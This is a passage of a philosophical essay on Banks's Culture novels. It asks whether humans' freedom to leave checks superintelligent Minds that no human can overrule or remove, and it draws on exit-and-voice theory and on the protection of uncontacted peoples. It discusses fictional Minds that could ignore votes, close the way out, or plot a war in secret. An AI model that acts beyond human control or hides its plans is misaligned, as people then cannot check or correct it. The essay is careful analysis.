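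This partly excuses the Minds' position. If most advanced civilisations end up building superhuman machines, it may be impossible to live out of range of them all, and no particular Hub is to blame for that. But the Minds have less of an excuse than a state does. Contact could promise never to interfere with people on certain planets, and Banks mentions no such promise. A small country has no comparable power to set aside land where nobody rules.

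Pettit excuses only the fact that people must live under some state. How the state uses its power still depends on someone's will, so he holds that it dominates its people unless they share equally in controlling it. As a test, he suggests that someone who loses a public decision should be able to put it down to tough luck. A woman on an Orbital who loses a vote on a new park can do that, since her vote counted as much as anyone's. But if the Hub ignored the result, neither she nor the winners could do anything about it. By this standard a state can be legitimate even if its people have nowhere else to go, provided that they control it, and leaving a few planets alone would not be enough to make the Minds legitimate.

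The AIs that design Minds already decide some of what they will want, and could presumably also have given humans some way to overrule a Mind. This counts against the objection that humans could never control anything as clever as a Mind, so their lack of control is a fact of nature too.

### Peoples who live outside the state

The nearest thing on Earth to a planet without Minds is the land of an uncontacted people, who know about outsiders and avoid them. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by Survival International, a London charity that campaigns for these groups, counts at least 196 of them in ten countries. Brazil has 124, and only eight live outside South America, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world’s 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). Some are leavers of a kind, such as the Yuri and the Passé, who retreated deep into the Colombian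 forest after rubber tappers, traffickers and missionaries invaded their land in the nineteenth century. Some Brazilian anthropologists call such peoples "refugees in their own land".

Brazil used to send agents to find isolated groups and settle them. It adopted a policy of no contact in 1987, under pressure from government staff who worked with Indigenous peoples. They had good reason, since Survival International estimates that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Funai, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, now monitors the groups and leaves it to them to initiate contact.

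On 16 November 2026, about twenty Awá people came out of the forest in the state of Maranhão, near a government post and a village of the neighbouring Guajajara people. They apparently asked for yams, and took them back into the forest. *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Indigenous Peoples warned against assuming that they had given up their isolation. Funai prepared for the risk of disease, but told Reuters that the state was still not seeking contact (*Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats*, 2026). Brazil seems to have treated the Awá as a considerate Contact would treat an emigrant.

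The isolated Awá may have come because they were hungry. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that Guajajara leaders thought some of the children and older people looked very thin, though Sarah Shenker of Survival International cautioned that nobody can know why they came without hearing it from the Awá. Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, writes that members of the group kept appearing over the following days, and quotes a fear that they "felt forced to". Intruders have been cutting down the surrounding forest for decades. If that has left the Awá short of food, the government needed to keep other people out as well as leave the Awá alone itself.

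Few groups can count on that. Survival International finds that 99 per cent of them face threats to their land. Logging threatens nearly 65 per cent and mining more than 40 per cent, while missionaries are trying to reach more than one group in six. At least 83 have no official recognition or protection of their territory, and getting it can take decades, as with a Brazilian claim that began in 1982 and succeeded in 2023. Survival International also warns that almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years if nothing changes. This is a campaigning organisation's projection, so it is less certain than the figures on land.

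Protection can also lapse when a government changes. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, an evangelical pastor took charge of Brazil's unit for uncontacted peoples and gained access to their coordinates, according to a campaigner interviewed in *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (Grattan, 2025). Bolsonaro's successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, raised the budget for protecting them. The uncontacted peoples had no vote in either man's election. In Peru, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people's territory* (Heath, 2026) puts the number of Mashco Piro, probably the largest uncontacted people in the world, at around 750. They could do little about the government's decision to block the proposal except shoot at people who came near them.

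The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, shoot arrows at outsiders. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed to convert them. India keeps visitors away and monitors the island without making contact, a policy it calls "eyes on, hands off". The islanders could not hold off a navy with arrows, so their independence rests on India's decision to respect it. The Shompen, most of whom are uncontacted, have as good a claim to be left alone, but the government plans to build a port, a city and a military base on their land on Great Nicobar, an island in the same Indian territory.

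A self-governing planet near the Culture would be much safer than the forest in Maranhão. Profit motivates most of the threats that Survival International lists, and the Culture doesn't need anyone's timber, gold or land. But the planet would still depend on a stronger neighbour's goodwill and willingness to act. Contact stops people with private starships from setting themselves up as gods, much as Funai is supposed to keep loggers away from the Awá. If Contact gave up its power to interfere, emigrants would be freer of the Minds, but they would lose some of their protection from everyone else.

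Uncontacted peoples have one advantage over her in that others can take a government to court on their behalf. In 2025, Grattan reports, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Ecuador had failed to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane. Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026) describes a hearing the same court held in September 2026 on whether Peru had violated the rights of the Mashco Piro and two other peoples. Banks mentions no court that could hear a case against Contact.

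## Whether the possibility of leaving restrains the Minds

The restraint argument is that fear of losing people can restrain a ruler, as courts can. If that fear works on the Minds, it protects even people who never think of leaving, so it would answer the powerlessness objection better than consent or refuge. Whether it restrains them depends largely on what a Mind would lose if people left.

### When departures hurt

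The theory behind the argument comes from Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that managers learn of their failings when people leave (exit), which reduces revenue or membership, or when people complain (voice), and that the managers then look for what has gone wrong. But a drop in membership worries managers only if they need the members.

Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways of the 1960s. Trucks easily took their business, even though the roads were poor and the peanut farms of the north were 800 miles from the ports. *Exit, voice, or loyalty… what should we do when things go wrong?* explains that the railways didn't improve because the state supported them financially, so they could survive losing customers. They had more to fear from angry shippers lobbying the government, but shippers who had already switched to trucks had little reason to lobby.

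Losing residents puts even less pressure on a Hub than losing customers put on the railways. Residents pay nothing to live on an Orbital, so their leaving creates no loss for a treasury to cover. If half of an Orbital's ten billion residents left, the Hub would have less work to do.

A ruler can still learn something from departures that do it no harm. Hirschman thought of decline as an accident that managers would correct once they noticed it, and a well-meaning Hub might be in that position. Banks similarly suggests that if everyone in a society is free to spend most of their time drugged, and chooses to, the society will know that something is badly wrong with reality and, he hopes, improve it. A Hub could likewise learn from a steady flow of people out of its Orbital that something is wrong. This helps people whose Hub wants to treat them well and has made a mistake, but not the people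 who need their Hub restrained because it knows what it is doing and doesn't care.

### How much worse life could get

A simple model shows how much bad treatment people would put up with before leaving. Let *u* be the value to a woman of her life under the Minds, *w* the value of the best life she could have outside, and *c* the value she would lose in getting there. She leaves when *u* is less than *w* − *c*.

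Suppose that *u* is 100, *w* is 30 and *c* is 10. Leaving is worth 20 to her, so the Minds could make her life worse by 80 before she would be better off leaving. If they doubled the value of her life to 200 and nothing else changed, they could make it worse by 180, so their generosity would more than double the amount they could take away without losing her.

Defenders of the Minds can fairly say that she is no worse off for this. Her life can't fall below 20 in either case, and in the meantime she lives twice as well. An employer who gives a clerk a pay rise doesn't wrong him just because a later pay cut could now be larger.

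But the restraint argument is supposed to explain why the Minds treat people well. In the model, the possibility of leaving explains why her life is worth at least 20, but not why it is worth 100 rather than 21. The rest must come from something else, such as the Minds' kindness, and the objection was that people have only that kindness to rely on.

In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaving causes losses, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Members who have a say in the policy get a share of the surplus from avoiding departures. Without a say, the woman in the example could have her life kept at just over 20, with no reason to leave and no part in deciding what happens to the other 80.

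Better terms for emigrants would narrow the margin. If taking the Culture's medicine with her raised the value of life outside to 70, the Minds could make her life worse by only 40. But the Culture decides whether emigrants keep its medicine, so the Minds have a large part in setting the margin that is supposed to restrain them.

People also differ in how much they value life elsewhere. Linter left because he preferred Earth, and Genar-Hofoen because he preferred the Affront, although nobody was treating either of them badly. Someone with forty descendants on the same Orbital might stay through almost anything. If life got slightly worse everywhere, the few people who were already half inclined to go would leave, and the Minds would notice only a small number of departures.

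### A game between a citizen and a ruler

So far the model has covered only the person who might leave. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder 2017) adds the ruler's side by turning Hirschman's ideas into a game. Before the game starts, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, such as money or a civil right. She can leave, accept the loss, or speak up. If she speaks up, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then leaves or stays.

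Staying and accepting the loss is worth 0 to her, and leaving is worth *E*. Keeping her is worth *L* to the government. Speaking up costs her *k* (the paper uses *c*, which here already stands for the cost of leaving). Both *L* and *k* are positive. The payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She accepts the loss and stays | 0 | 1 + *L* |
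| She speaks up and the government gives way | 1 − *k* | *L* |
| She speaks up, the government ignores her, and she leaves | *E* − *k* | 1 |
| She speaks up, the government ignores her, and she stays | −*k* | 1 + *L* |

The solution starts from the last move, where a citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if *E* is greater than 0. If she will stay anyway, the government does best to ignore her, because it then keeps both her and what it took. If she would leave, the government must choose between keeping her, worth *L*, and keeping what it took, worth 1. It therefore gives way only if she can credibly threaten to leave and *L* is greater than 1. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent on a citizen if it values her loyalty more than what it took, and autonomous if it doesn't.

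Suppose leaving is worth 0.3 to her and speaking up lowers her payoff by 0.1. A ruler that needs her might value her loyalty at 2. It gets 2 by giving way and only 1 by ignoring her, so it gives way, and she ends up with 0.9. A ruler that hardly needs her might value her loyalty at 0.1. She knows it would ignore her, so she leaves without speaking up and gets 0.3. Being able to leave helps her, because she would otherwise get nothing, but it does not restrain the ruler, which keeps what it took.

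In a longer version of the game, the ruler first decides whether to take anything. An autonomous ruler always does. A dependent one takes only from citizens who can't credibly leave, so the others never need to complain. The absence of protest in the Culture could therefore mean that its people are powerful, or that they know protest is useless. The paper's example of quiet power is the Wallenbergs, an inconspicuous Swedish family whose motto means "To be, not to be seen" and who reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s.

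Going by the earlier numbers, most people in the Culture would probably fail the game's first condition. Suppose a Hub takes away something worth 10 to a woman. Staying is now worth 90 to her and leaving 20, so she can't credibly threaten to leave, and the Hub can ignore her even if it would hate to lose her. Leaving becomes the better choice only when the Hub has taken more than 80. Even then, the Hub will give way only if it values her staying more than what it took.

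Clark and colleagues use East Germany to show that the threat of departure can move a government. By 1961 the regime understood that it relied on its citizens, and it built the Berlin Wall to keep them in. For decades most of them stayed quiet, and most observers thought the regime was stable and fairly independent of them. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Crowds soon protested in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the Party eventually opened the Wall. The open border was not the only cause, since much else had changed by then, above all in Moscow, but the case is still a good example of people gaining a voice once they could leave.

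The Minds' willingness to let people leave the Culture is poor evidence that fear of departures restrains them. A ruler that needs its people has the most to fear from their leaving, and so the strongest reason to stop them. The Minds may let people go on principle, or because they lose little when people leave.

### What a Mind would miss

If a Mind depends on people at all, it must be for something other than labour or taxes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there is no such dependence, writing in *Amputation of Destiny* that the Minds "don't need the humans", even though the humans need to feel useful. One commenter disagreed, citing the few humans, such as Fal 'Ngeestra, whose judgement the Minds value because it is so reliably right. That may give those few some influence, but not the rest of the thirty trillion.

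The same commenter argued that Minds could gain from trading with humans, just as a country that is better at making everything still gains by buying from a less productive neighbour. Someone replied that this fails if the two compete for the same resources. A Mind could make a thousand things from the matter a human would need to make one, so it would do better to use the matter itself. On that view, the Minds would gain whenever a human left. But neither argument fits the Culture very well, because it has more matter and energy than it wants.

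The best evidence that Minds need people is in a passage from *Consider Phlebas* that Yudkowsky quotes. The narrator says the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", which its machines share with its humans. A Hub that felt useful because it looked after ten billion people would lose something important if they all left. But in the same passage, the Culture satisfies this urge through Contact's work in other civilisations, where there will always be people to help. Banks also writes in his later essay that in AIs a desire for experience largely replaces the need to feel useful, so an abandoned Hub could turn to another pursuit, such as astronomy.

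The *Sleeper Service* shows how well a Mind can manage without a population. Ships of its type usually hold millions of people, but for forty years Dajeil was more or less its only waking human company, and it spent the time building some 80,000 warships. Yet it cared about her a great deal. When the other Minds needed it for the crisis in *Excession*, it demanded that they bring Genar-Hofoen aboard, hoping to reconcile him with her. If Dajeil had threatened to leave over some grievance, the ship might well have given way.

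A human who threatened to leave a ship would have real leverage, but only if the ship had grown fond of her. If a resident whom the Hub barely notices made the same threat, the Hub would wish him well and let him go.

The game also depends on how much the ruler wants the thing it takes. A Mind has no use for anyone's house or savings, so it has little to gain from most kinds of mistreatment. It would probably give up a plan for a new lake if even a few residents were preparing to leave. But the Minds who plotted the war in *Excession* thought they had a moral duty to stop the Affront's cruelty, and losing some disgusted passengers would hardly matter by comparison. The threat of leaving is therefore more likely to work on questions a Mind doesn't care much about than on those where it is sure that it is right.

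### Exit as a remedy for domination

Republican political theorists, who understand freedom as the absence of domination, disagree about how much a right to leave can reduce domination. Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. The harder it is for them to leave, the more they depend on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists generally accept that domination comes in degrees. Someone who can leave easily is therefore less dominated than someone who can't, even if their rulers are equally powerful.

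This helps the Culture's defenders somewhat, but it also has an awkward consequence for them. If everything a person would give up counts as a loss from leaving, then in the earlier example her loss rises from 80 to 180 when the Minds double the value of her life. On this reading, they have made her more dependent by being kind to her. The same thing happens in ordinary life. A man whose rich uncle pays for his house, his car and his children's school is better off, but also more careful not to offend his uncle.

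*Exit Left* (Taylor 2017) argues that republicans have neglected exit. They usually try to restrain power by giving people a voice, through votes, courts or trade unions. Taylor would rather make it easier to leave, because the officials who enforce a right to be heard may abuse their own powers. A woman with a violent husband is safest if she can divorce him, get a restraining order that the police will enforce, and earn a living. If he knows she can leave, he may also treat her better.

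He sets three conditions for the possibility of leaving to fully restrain an abuser. The law must allow people to leave, they must have the means to do so, and the abuser must lose something when they go. The Culture meets the first condition and, for most people, does quite well on the second. The third is a problem because a Hub, unlike the husband who wants his wife to stay, may not mind whether people leave.

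Taylor's best historical evidence is the Great Migration, in which African Americans left the South during the Jim Crow era. Some southern cities and states responded by cracking down on lynching and improving schools, because they wanted to keep cheap labour. The example is impressive because those governments had no affection for the people who were leaving. But they needed those people's work, whereas nobody in the Culture needs anyone's work. Taylor also accepts that most of the progress came through politics and the courts, and that the freedom to leave does little to restrain whole nations.

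Elizabeth Anderson is much more sceptical in *Private Government* (2017), which is about employers. She answers the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who claimed that a boss has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, since either side can end the arrangement. Anderson replies that this is like saying that "Mussolini was not a dictator, because Italians could emigrate". She adds that the threat to quit is weak, since workers who quit are ineligible for unemployment insurance and so often lose more than if they had been fired. The Independent Institute's review of her book blames government policy for part of the problem, but agrees that the threat is weak when dozens of applicants are waiting to take the job.

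Anderson allows that a right to emigrate may give rulers a reason to hold back, but argues that they still have the power they choose not to use. If every Mind dreaded losing its residents, people would be safer, but no human could order a Mind to do anything or remove it from its post.

This may be too strict. If a woman could drop a ruler as easily as she changes grocers, it would be odd to call her the ruler's subject. Even Pettit, who doubts that emigration can restrain a state, grants in a passage Taylor quotes that being able to set an arrangement aside at will "would make for a certain sort of control". Italians in the 1930s couldn't set Mussolini's rule aside at will, because they had to give up their country to escape it. In the Culture, whether being able to leave gives a person control therefore depends on which ruler she is trying to leave.

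### One Mind or all of them

Leaving a particular Mind is easy, and people who travel see how other Minds treat their guests. Suppose that a woman's life would be worth 100 on either her own Orbital or the next one, but moving would reduce that by 5. Her Hub can then make her life worse by only 5 before she is better off moving, compared with 80 if her only choice were to leave the Culture.

Taylor finds the same pattern in the work of the economist Charles Tiebout, who imagined people choosing among many towns according to their services and taxes. If officials in one town demanded bribes, residents would leave and the town would lose revenue. A Hub has no revenue, but it could lose its reputation. In the novels, Minds judge one another partly by how well they treat the people in their care, and they generally choose Hubs from among well-regarded ship Minds. A Hub whose Orbital emptied would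 be publicly humiliated. Banks's remark that even arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to their guests also suggests that ships care what their guests think, since otherwise they wouldn't bother to pretend.

The residents of an Orbital could probably check a vain Hub Mind by moving out. This is the most convincing form of the restraint argument, and it weakens the powerlessness objection, which assumes that humans, even acting together, have no way to check a Mind.

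The novels offer little direct support for this, however. It is hard to find a Mind in them that changes its behaviour because people have left. The clearest case of a Mind losing its reputation is the *Grey Area*, which was shunned by other Minds but could still read people's thoughts whenever it liked. If residents can punish a Hub only by making other Minds think less of it, they depend on those Minds to care.

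Competition between Hubs also can't determine how well Minds in general treat people, because by moving, the woman can punish a Hub that falls below the common standard but not the Minds who set it. Suppose every Hub made life worse by 50. Her Orbital would now be worth 50 to her, moving to another would be worth 45, and leaving the Culture would still be worth only 20, so she would stay where she was.

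Anderson makes this point about workers who may choose any employer as long as it is a private government. She compares them with citizens of the Communist bloc, supposing they had been free to emigrate to any country behind the Iron Curtain. She thinks this freedom would probably have softened Communist rule, but asks why dictators should set the baseline for the competition. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* goes further, arguing that capitalists dominate workers even when workers can easily leave any particular firm, and even when a basic income would let them give up employment altogether.

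A defender of the Minds can answer that a general decline in how Hubs treat humans would be hard to sustain. If all the other Hubs became mean, one that stayed generous would attract billions of people. Cartels often collapse in a similar way, because each member is tempted to win customers from the rest. But Hubs would be tempted only if they wanted more residents. The Minds also wouldn't need to conspire. AIs design the Culture's AIs, so the Minds may well share opinions about how to treat humans, and then they would all drift in the same direction.

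Orbitals differ in almost everything, so if Hubs competed for residents, one of them might be expected to attract people who feel powerless by letting humans overrule it. Banks describes no such Orbital. Perhaps too few people want one. Or perhaps Hubs will compete by offering better parks and parties but not by giving up control, in which case moving between Orbitals does not answer the complaint that humans are powerless.

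Secrecy limits the check on single Minds as well. Nobody could leave a ship in protest at the plot in *Excession* while the plot was secret. Passengers can leave a ship that treats them badly, but this does not protect outsiders such as the Affront, whom the plotters meant to conquer and who did not live under a Mind they could leave.

### Losing the critics

Departures can also make an organisation worse. Hirschman observed that the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, though they would be the best at complaining. When a state school declines, the most determined parents move their children to private schools. Losing those parents' complaints harms the school more than losing pupils prompts it to improve. Hirschman saw the same thing in American inner cities, where desegregation let middle-class Black families move out, leaving their former neighbours with fewer people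 to fight for them. Years later he described much of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* as an attempt to persuade readers of the value of voice.

Nobody needs money to leave the Culture, so the people who go are those with the strongest convictions. The Peace Faction is the main example. If a hundred people vote sixty to forty for a war, and thirty of the forty opponents then leave, the next vote will be sixty to ten. Banks gives no figures for the vote on the Idiran War, but the Peace Faction's departure must have had a similar effect, because it removed many of the people and machines most opposed to force from later votes.

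They also put more pressure on the Culture than any single emigrant could, because whole Orbitals and their Minds left together and many of those who left set terms for coming back. Their departure still did not change the policy that caused it. It also meant they could not vote on later decisions, though they might have lost every one of those votes if they had stayed.

Taylor accepts that departures can silence the people left behind, but thinks the remedy is to make leaving even easier. In the school example, the poor suffer because only richer parents can get out. If poor parents could also leave and take the school's funding with them, the school would have to listen to everyone. He expects the most vulnerable people to become less safe as leaving gets easier, then safer again once it is easy enough for them to leave too. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to the game described above,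 also argues that citizens have less power when leaving is moderately hard than when it is easy. But it argues that they have power when leaving is very hard too, presumably because those who can't get out have to fight for improvements.

Moving between Orbitals is easy. Leaving the Minds altogether is moderately hard, so a person with strong convictions will do it, while someone who would merely prefer a human government will not. The people most likely to organise a campaign for human control are therefore also the most likely to be gone when it is needed. Linter, who thought the Culture's whole way of life was a mistake, settled on Earth, while Sma, who thought he was wrong, stayed in the Culture. Losing a few people like Linter matters because campaigns usually start with a few people, even though their votes would make no difference among trillions.

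## Who keeps the way out open

Linter was able to leave the Culture because a Mind let him. The exit reply depends on Minds continuing to let people leave. If they stopped, staying would no longer be evidence of agreement, other civilisations would be out of reach, and no Mind would need to worry about losing anyone. Defenders therefore have to explain what ensures that people can still leave. Writers who design societies around a right to leave usually make a central authority responsible for protecting that right, and then have to explain what prevents the authority from abusing its power.

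### Nozick's framework for utopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known society of this kind in the third part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any single community could suit people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses. He proposed instead a *framework*, a society of many communities that people may found, join and leave. A community's rules can be as strict as its members choose, because nobody has to live there. The members of a small communist community, for example, may refuse to let anybody opt out of equal sharing.

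Nozick begins by supposing that you can create any world by imagining it, including its people, but that they have the same power and may leave for worlds of their own. If you made them servants and treated them badly, they would imagine a better world and go there. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Nozick compares these worlds to firms competing for workers, each of which has to offer people what their presence is worth.

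Nozick forbids creators from knowingly designing people who are bound to prefer the world they are in. Otherwise, a creator could cheat by imagining people who want nothing more than to live in the creator's world, "even though in it they are abject slaves".

This rule is easy to set for imaginary worlds, but in a real society somebody would have to enforce it. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that Nozick's test depends only on whether people now prefer the community they live in, not on how they came to prefer it. A community would pass if its leaders had brainwashed or killed everyone who was unhappy there. It could even forbid people to leave, provided nobody wanted to. An authority that acted only on complaints would miss some of the worst communities, because nobody there would complain.

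Real communities also differ from imaginary worlds in that they can invade one another, moving between them costs money, and some will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick therefore needs a central authority to stop communities from seizing each other's people and property, settle their disputes, and enforce each person's right to leave.

He admits that enforcing this right would be complicated. A community may have paid for a woman's medical training because she agreed to practise there. A man may be abandoning his family or fleeing punishment. Somebody has to decide what leavers may take with them. Children are a harder case because they need to learn what other ways of life exist, and parents in a strict town may not want theirs to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

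Nozick also sees that "leave if you don't like it" is a hard thing to tell someone whose community has changed around her after forty years. He remarks that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America excused Tsarist Russia. He suggests that people join a community only under a contract that compensates them if the community changes, and they could spend the compensation on leaving. This would help a careful adult who joins from outside, but people born in a community, like most of those in the Culture, have no chance to bargain first.

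Contracts can also keep people in. As Bader observes, Nozick's theory of rights would let a community hold a man to a promise to stay for ten years, even if he came to hate the place. Nozick's argument about utopia implies that the community should let him go, since a man forced to stay is not living in the best community he can think of. Nozick's central authority would have to decide whether to enforce the promise.

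Nozick says very little about what would control the authority itself. He calls the problem difficult and important, but has "nothing special to add" to what others have written about federations and checks and balances. That was reasonable in a chapter about utopia, but the exit reply depends on how the authority is controlled.

### Alexander's archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a livelier version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2014). A wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a free galleon to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians, followers of Ayn Rand, and dieters who can't resist doughnuts all found communities with rules to suit them. The wizard doesn't want to rule, but he sets up a united government called UniGov, with an army that crushes any community that invades another. UniGov also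 deals with harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions, and stops communities from broadcasting to neighbours who don't want to listen.

UniGov's most important work concerns children. Suppose a couple in the Christian colony have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. She can ask for a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and the next day UniGov will fly her to a community that suits her. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Because a child may not know that she can leave, every child takes a UniGov class about the other communities and how to find the embassy. The capital accepts anybody who wants to live there.

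This would meet many of Okin's worries about girls who have a right to leave but no real chance of using it. The daughter has information, transport, a destination and a protector. But it takes a lot of government to provide them. UniGov has an army, taxes, strict laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class for every child, although Alexander says it does very little. It also charges extra tax to parents who move to a community for its expensive schools and leave once their children have grown up. Kukathas, who distrusts states that judge how people raise their children, would probably dislike the class as much as the Christian parents would.

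Alexander himself doubts that many people would use such a right. Americans can simply drive to another state and settle there, but few do it for political reasons. He asks, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" People who seldom use a way out may also be slow to notice when somebody closes it.

### The guarantor nobody can leave

UniGov will fly the daughter away from her parents' colony, but no embassy will help her leave UniGov. It commands the only army, supplies the galleons and teaches the class about where people can go. Alexander mentions a barbaric world outside the archipelago, but it doesn't sound like much of an alternative. Bader makes a similar point about Nozick, whose framework lets people choose their community but not the framework itself. Bader does not hold this against Nozick in particular, because every framework imposes its ideals on people who would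 prefer a different one, and they cannot all have their way.

A higher authority could guarantee the right to leave UniGov, but then nobody would guarantee the right to leave the higher authority. Adding another authority above that one would leave the same problem. Something other than a right to leave must restrain whoever is at the top.

In a democracy, voice is the main thing that keeps the way out open. If officials wrongly refuse a woman a passport, a court can overrule them, and if the government changes the law to keep her in, the voters can dismiss it. No single person or office is at the top. Judges need the police to carry out their rulings, the police need the legislature to pay them, and the legislators need votes, including those of judges and police officers. Nozick's mention of checks and balances suggests he had something like this in mind.

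Defenders of the Minds can't easily adopt this solution, because they offer the freedom to leave as an answer to people's lack of voice. If humans could control whoever keeps the way out open, they would already have some of the power that, according to the objection, they lack. Without that control, their freedom to leave depends on rulers they can neither check nor remove, which was the original complaint.

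The Culture also lacks a separation that Nozick and Alexander both assume, between the community someone leaves and the body that protects her right to leave. Alexander's UniGov is not a party to the quarrel between the daughter and her colony. A woman who wants to leave the Minds has to ask Minds for the ship, for surgery if she needs it, and for most of her information about her destination. Minds often disagree with one another, so perhaps they are not a single party, but if one refuses her, she can only ask another.

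### Permission and freedom

Suppose the church runs the embassy well and has never turned anyone away. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a person's options to doors, and thought she is free if nobody blocks any of them, even those she doesn't want to use. By that standard, everyone in the colony is free to go. Pettit thinks the doors must be open and that there must also be no doorkeeper, as IEET's *Freedom* explains.

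The magazine Prospect describes one of Pettit's favourite examples, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has great power over her but hardly ever uses it. He forbids macaroons, which she can hide in her skirts, and otherwise she does much as she likes. Pettit thinks she isn't free, because she does everything with Torvald's permission, which he can withdraw whenever he likes. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, she would be free except for the ban on macaroons.

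Pettit supports this with an argument about flattery. In his example, a doorkeeper dislikes you and means to shut a door in your face. If his goodwill were enough to make you free, you could free yourself by flattering him until he changed his mind, which Pettit finds absurd. Flattery may get you through the door, but having to use it is a sign that you are in his power. Pettit takes this idea from republicans such as the eighteenth-century writer Richard Price, who denied that people are free if they depend on a master's "indulgence" or "accidental mildness".

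As far as Banks's texts show, a woman in the Culture who asks to emigrate will be allowed to leave. But the Minds could refuse, and no human could make them reconsider. On Pettit's view, her permission to leave is extremely dependable but falls short of freedom. Linter still had to consider his ship's conscience, though he didn't have to fawn on it.

A defender can say Torvald is a poor comparison, because he is vain and turns on Nora when she embarrasses him. A Mind's respect for people's choices may be much steadier. If it would let the woman go no matter how rude she was, she has no need to charm it, so the argument about flattery doesn't apply to her.

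A Culture citizen's freedom to leave might even be more secure than that of a citizen of a constitutional state. Suppose the state has a one in a hundred chance each year of abolishing the right to emigrate. The right would then have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting through a life of four hundred years. If the chance that the Minds will close the way out is one in a million each year, it has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of staying open that long. With these odds, someone who mainly wants to be sure of getting out should choose to live under the Minds.

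Pettit answers that the figures measure the wrong thing. They show how likely the doorkeeper is to shut the door, but he objects to anyone being able to shut it "at will and with impunity". The doorkeeper's good character affects only what he wants to do. It doesn't restrict what he can get away with, as a law enforced by a court would. If Torvald took a drug that made him kind for life, Nora would be much luckier, but she would still need his permission.

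The defender can fairly reply that courts consist of people too. A right to leave means little if judges won't uphold it or border soldiers ignore the judges, so every guarantee depends on somebody's character. But a constitution depends on the characters of many people at once. Voters can remove a minister who wants to lock everyone in, and he needs the help of officials, judges and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. Torvald needs nobody's help, so the Minds resemble him to the extent that one of them, or all of them together, could close the way out without anyone being able to resist.

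### What keeps it open in the Culture

A person's way out is more secure if she controls the means of leaving, if rival powers would help her, if somebody can enforce rules on her behalf, or if the rulers have good character. Banks's texts include some of each of these protections except enforceable rules.

An emigrant needs a starship to get from an Orbital to another star. The ring is ten million kilometres round and turns about once a day, so anything released from its outer surface flies off at more than a hundred kilometres a second. Even at that speed, it would take some ten thousand years to reach a star four light years away. The Culture's starships all have Minds of their own, except for the private ships without an AI that Banks allows to determined megalomaniacs. Anyone who had one could leave without asking a Mind to take them.

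A ship would help someone leave the Culture if the Minds were merely unhelpful, but not if they were determined to stop her. The Hub directs the traffic of departing ships, and Contact can follow her anywhere. She would also have to get the ship, presumably from the Culture's own factories. Banks argues that a state can't easily hold a ship, but this benefits whoever controls the ship, and Minds control nearly all of them.

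Rival powers give her more protection, at least against a single Hub. Cruise ships carry people between habitats all the time, and each has a Mind that doesn't take orders from the Hub. A Hub that wanted to keep her would need every visiting ship to refuse her passage. In this respect the Culture divides power much as a constitution does, and its Minds are less like Torvald than they first appear.

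If the Minds agreed to stop a human from leaving, she would need help from another major civilisation or a breakaway group. The Peace Faction might offer her a berth but would hardly go to war for her. Minds also don't always act against conduct they disapprove of, as their mild treatment of the *Grey Area* shows.

The Culture has no enforceable rule that would help someone whose Hub refused to let her leave. Her neighbours could call a ballot, but the Hub would normally carry out the result. They could also publish sarcastic articles about the refusal, which is how the Culture usually deals with bad manners. Banks says that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, but he mentions nobody whose job is to uphold that principle.

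The Culture can still restrain dangerous individuals, and in *Excession* it even destroys the occasional rogue Mind. It might well do something similar to a Hub that imprisoned its residents. But other Minds would decide whether to act, and the residents would have no right they could make anyone enforce.

Whether people stay free to leave therefore depends mostly on the Minds' character, and there is good evidence that the Minds can be trusted. The *Arbitrary* let Linter stay on Earth against its own judgement. The departure of the Peace Faction was a harder test, because states are least willing to let people go when a war is coming, yet the Culture let a large minority leave with their ships and Orbitals. But that minority included Minds, so forcing it to stay might have started a second war. It is harder to find a story in which the Minds badly want to keep a great many humans, could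 easily do so, and still let them go. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the chance that the Minds would stop people from leaving is one in a million or one in a thousand.

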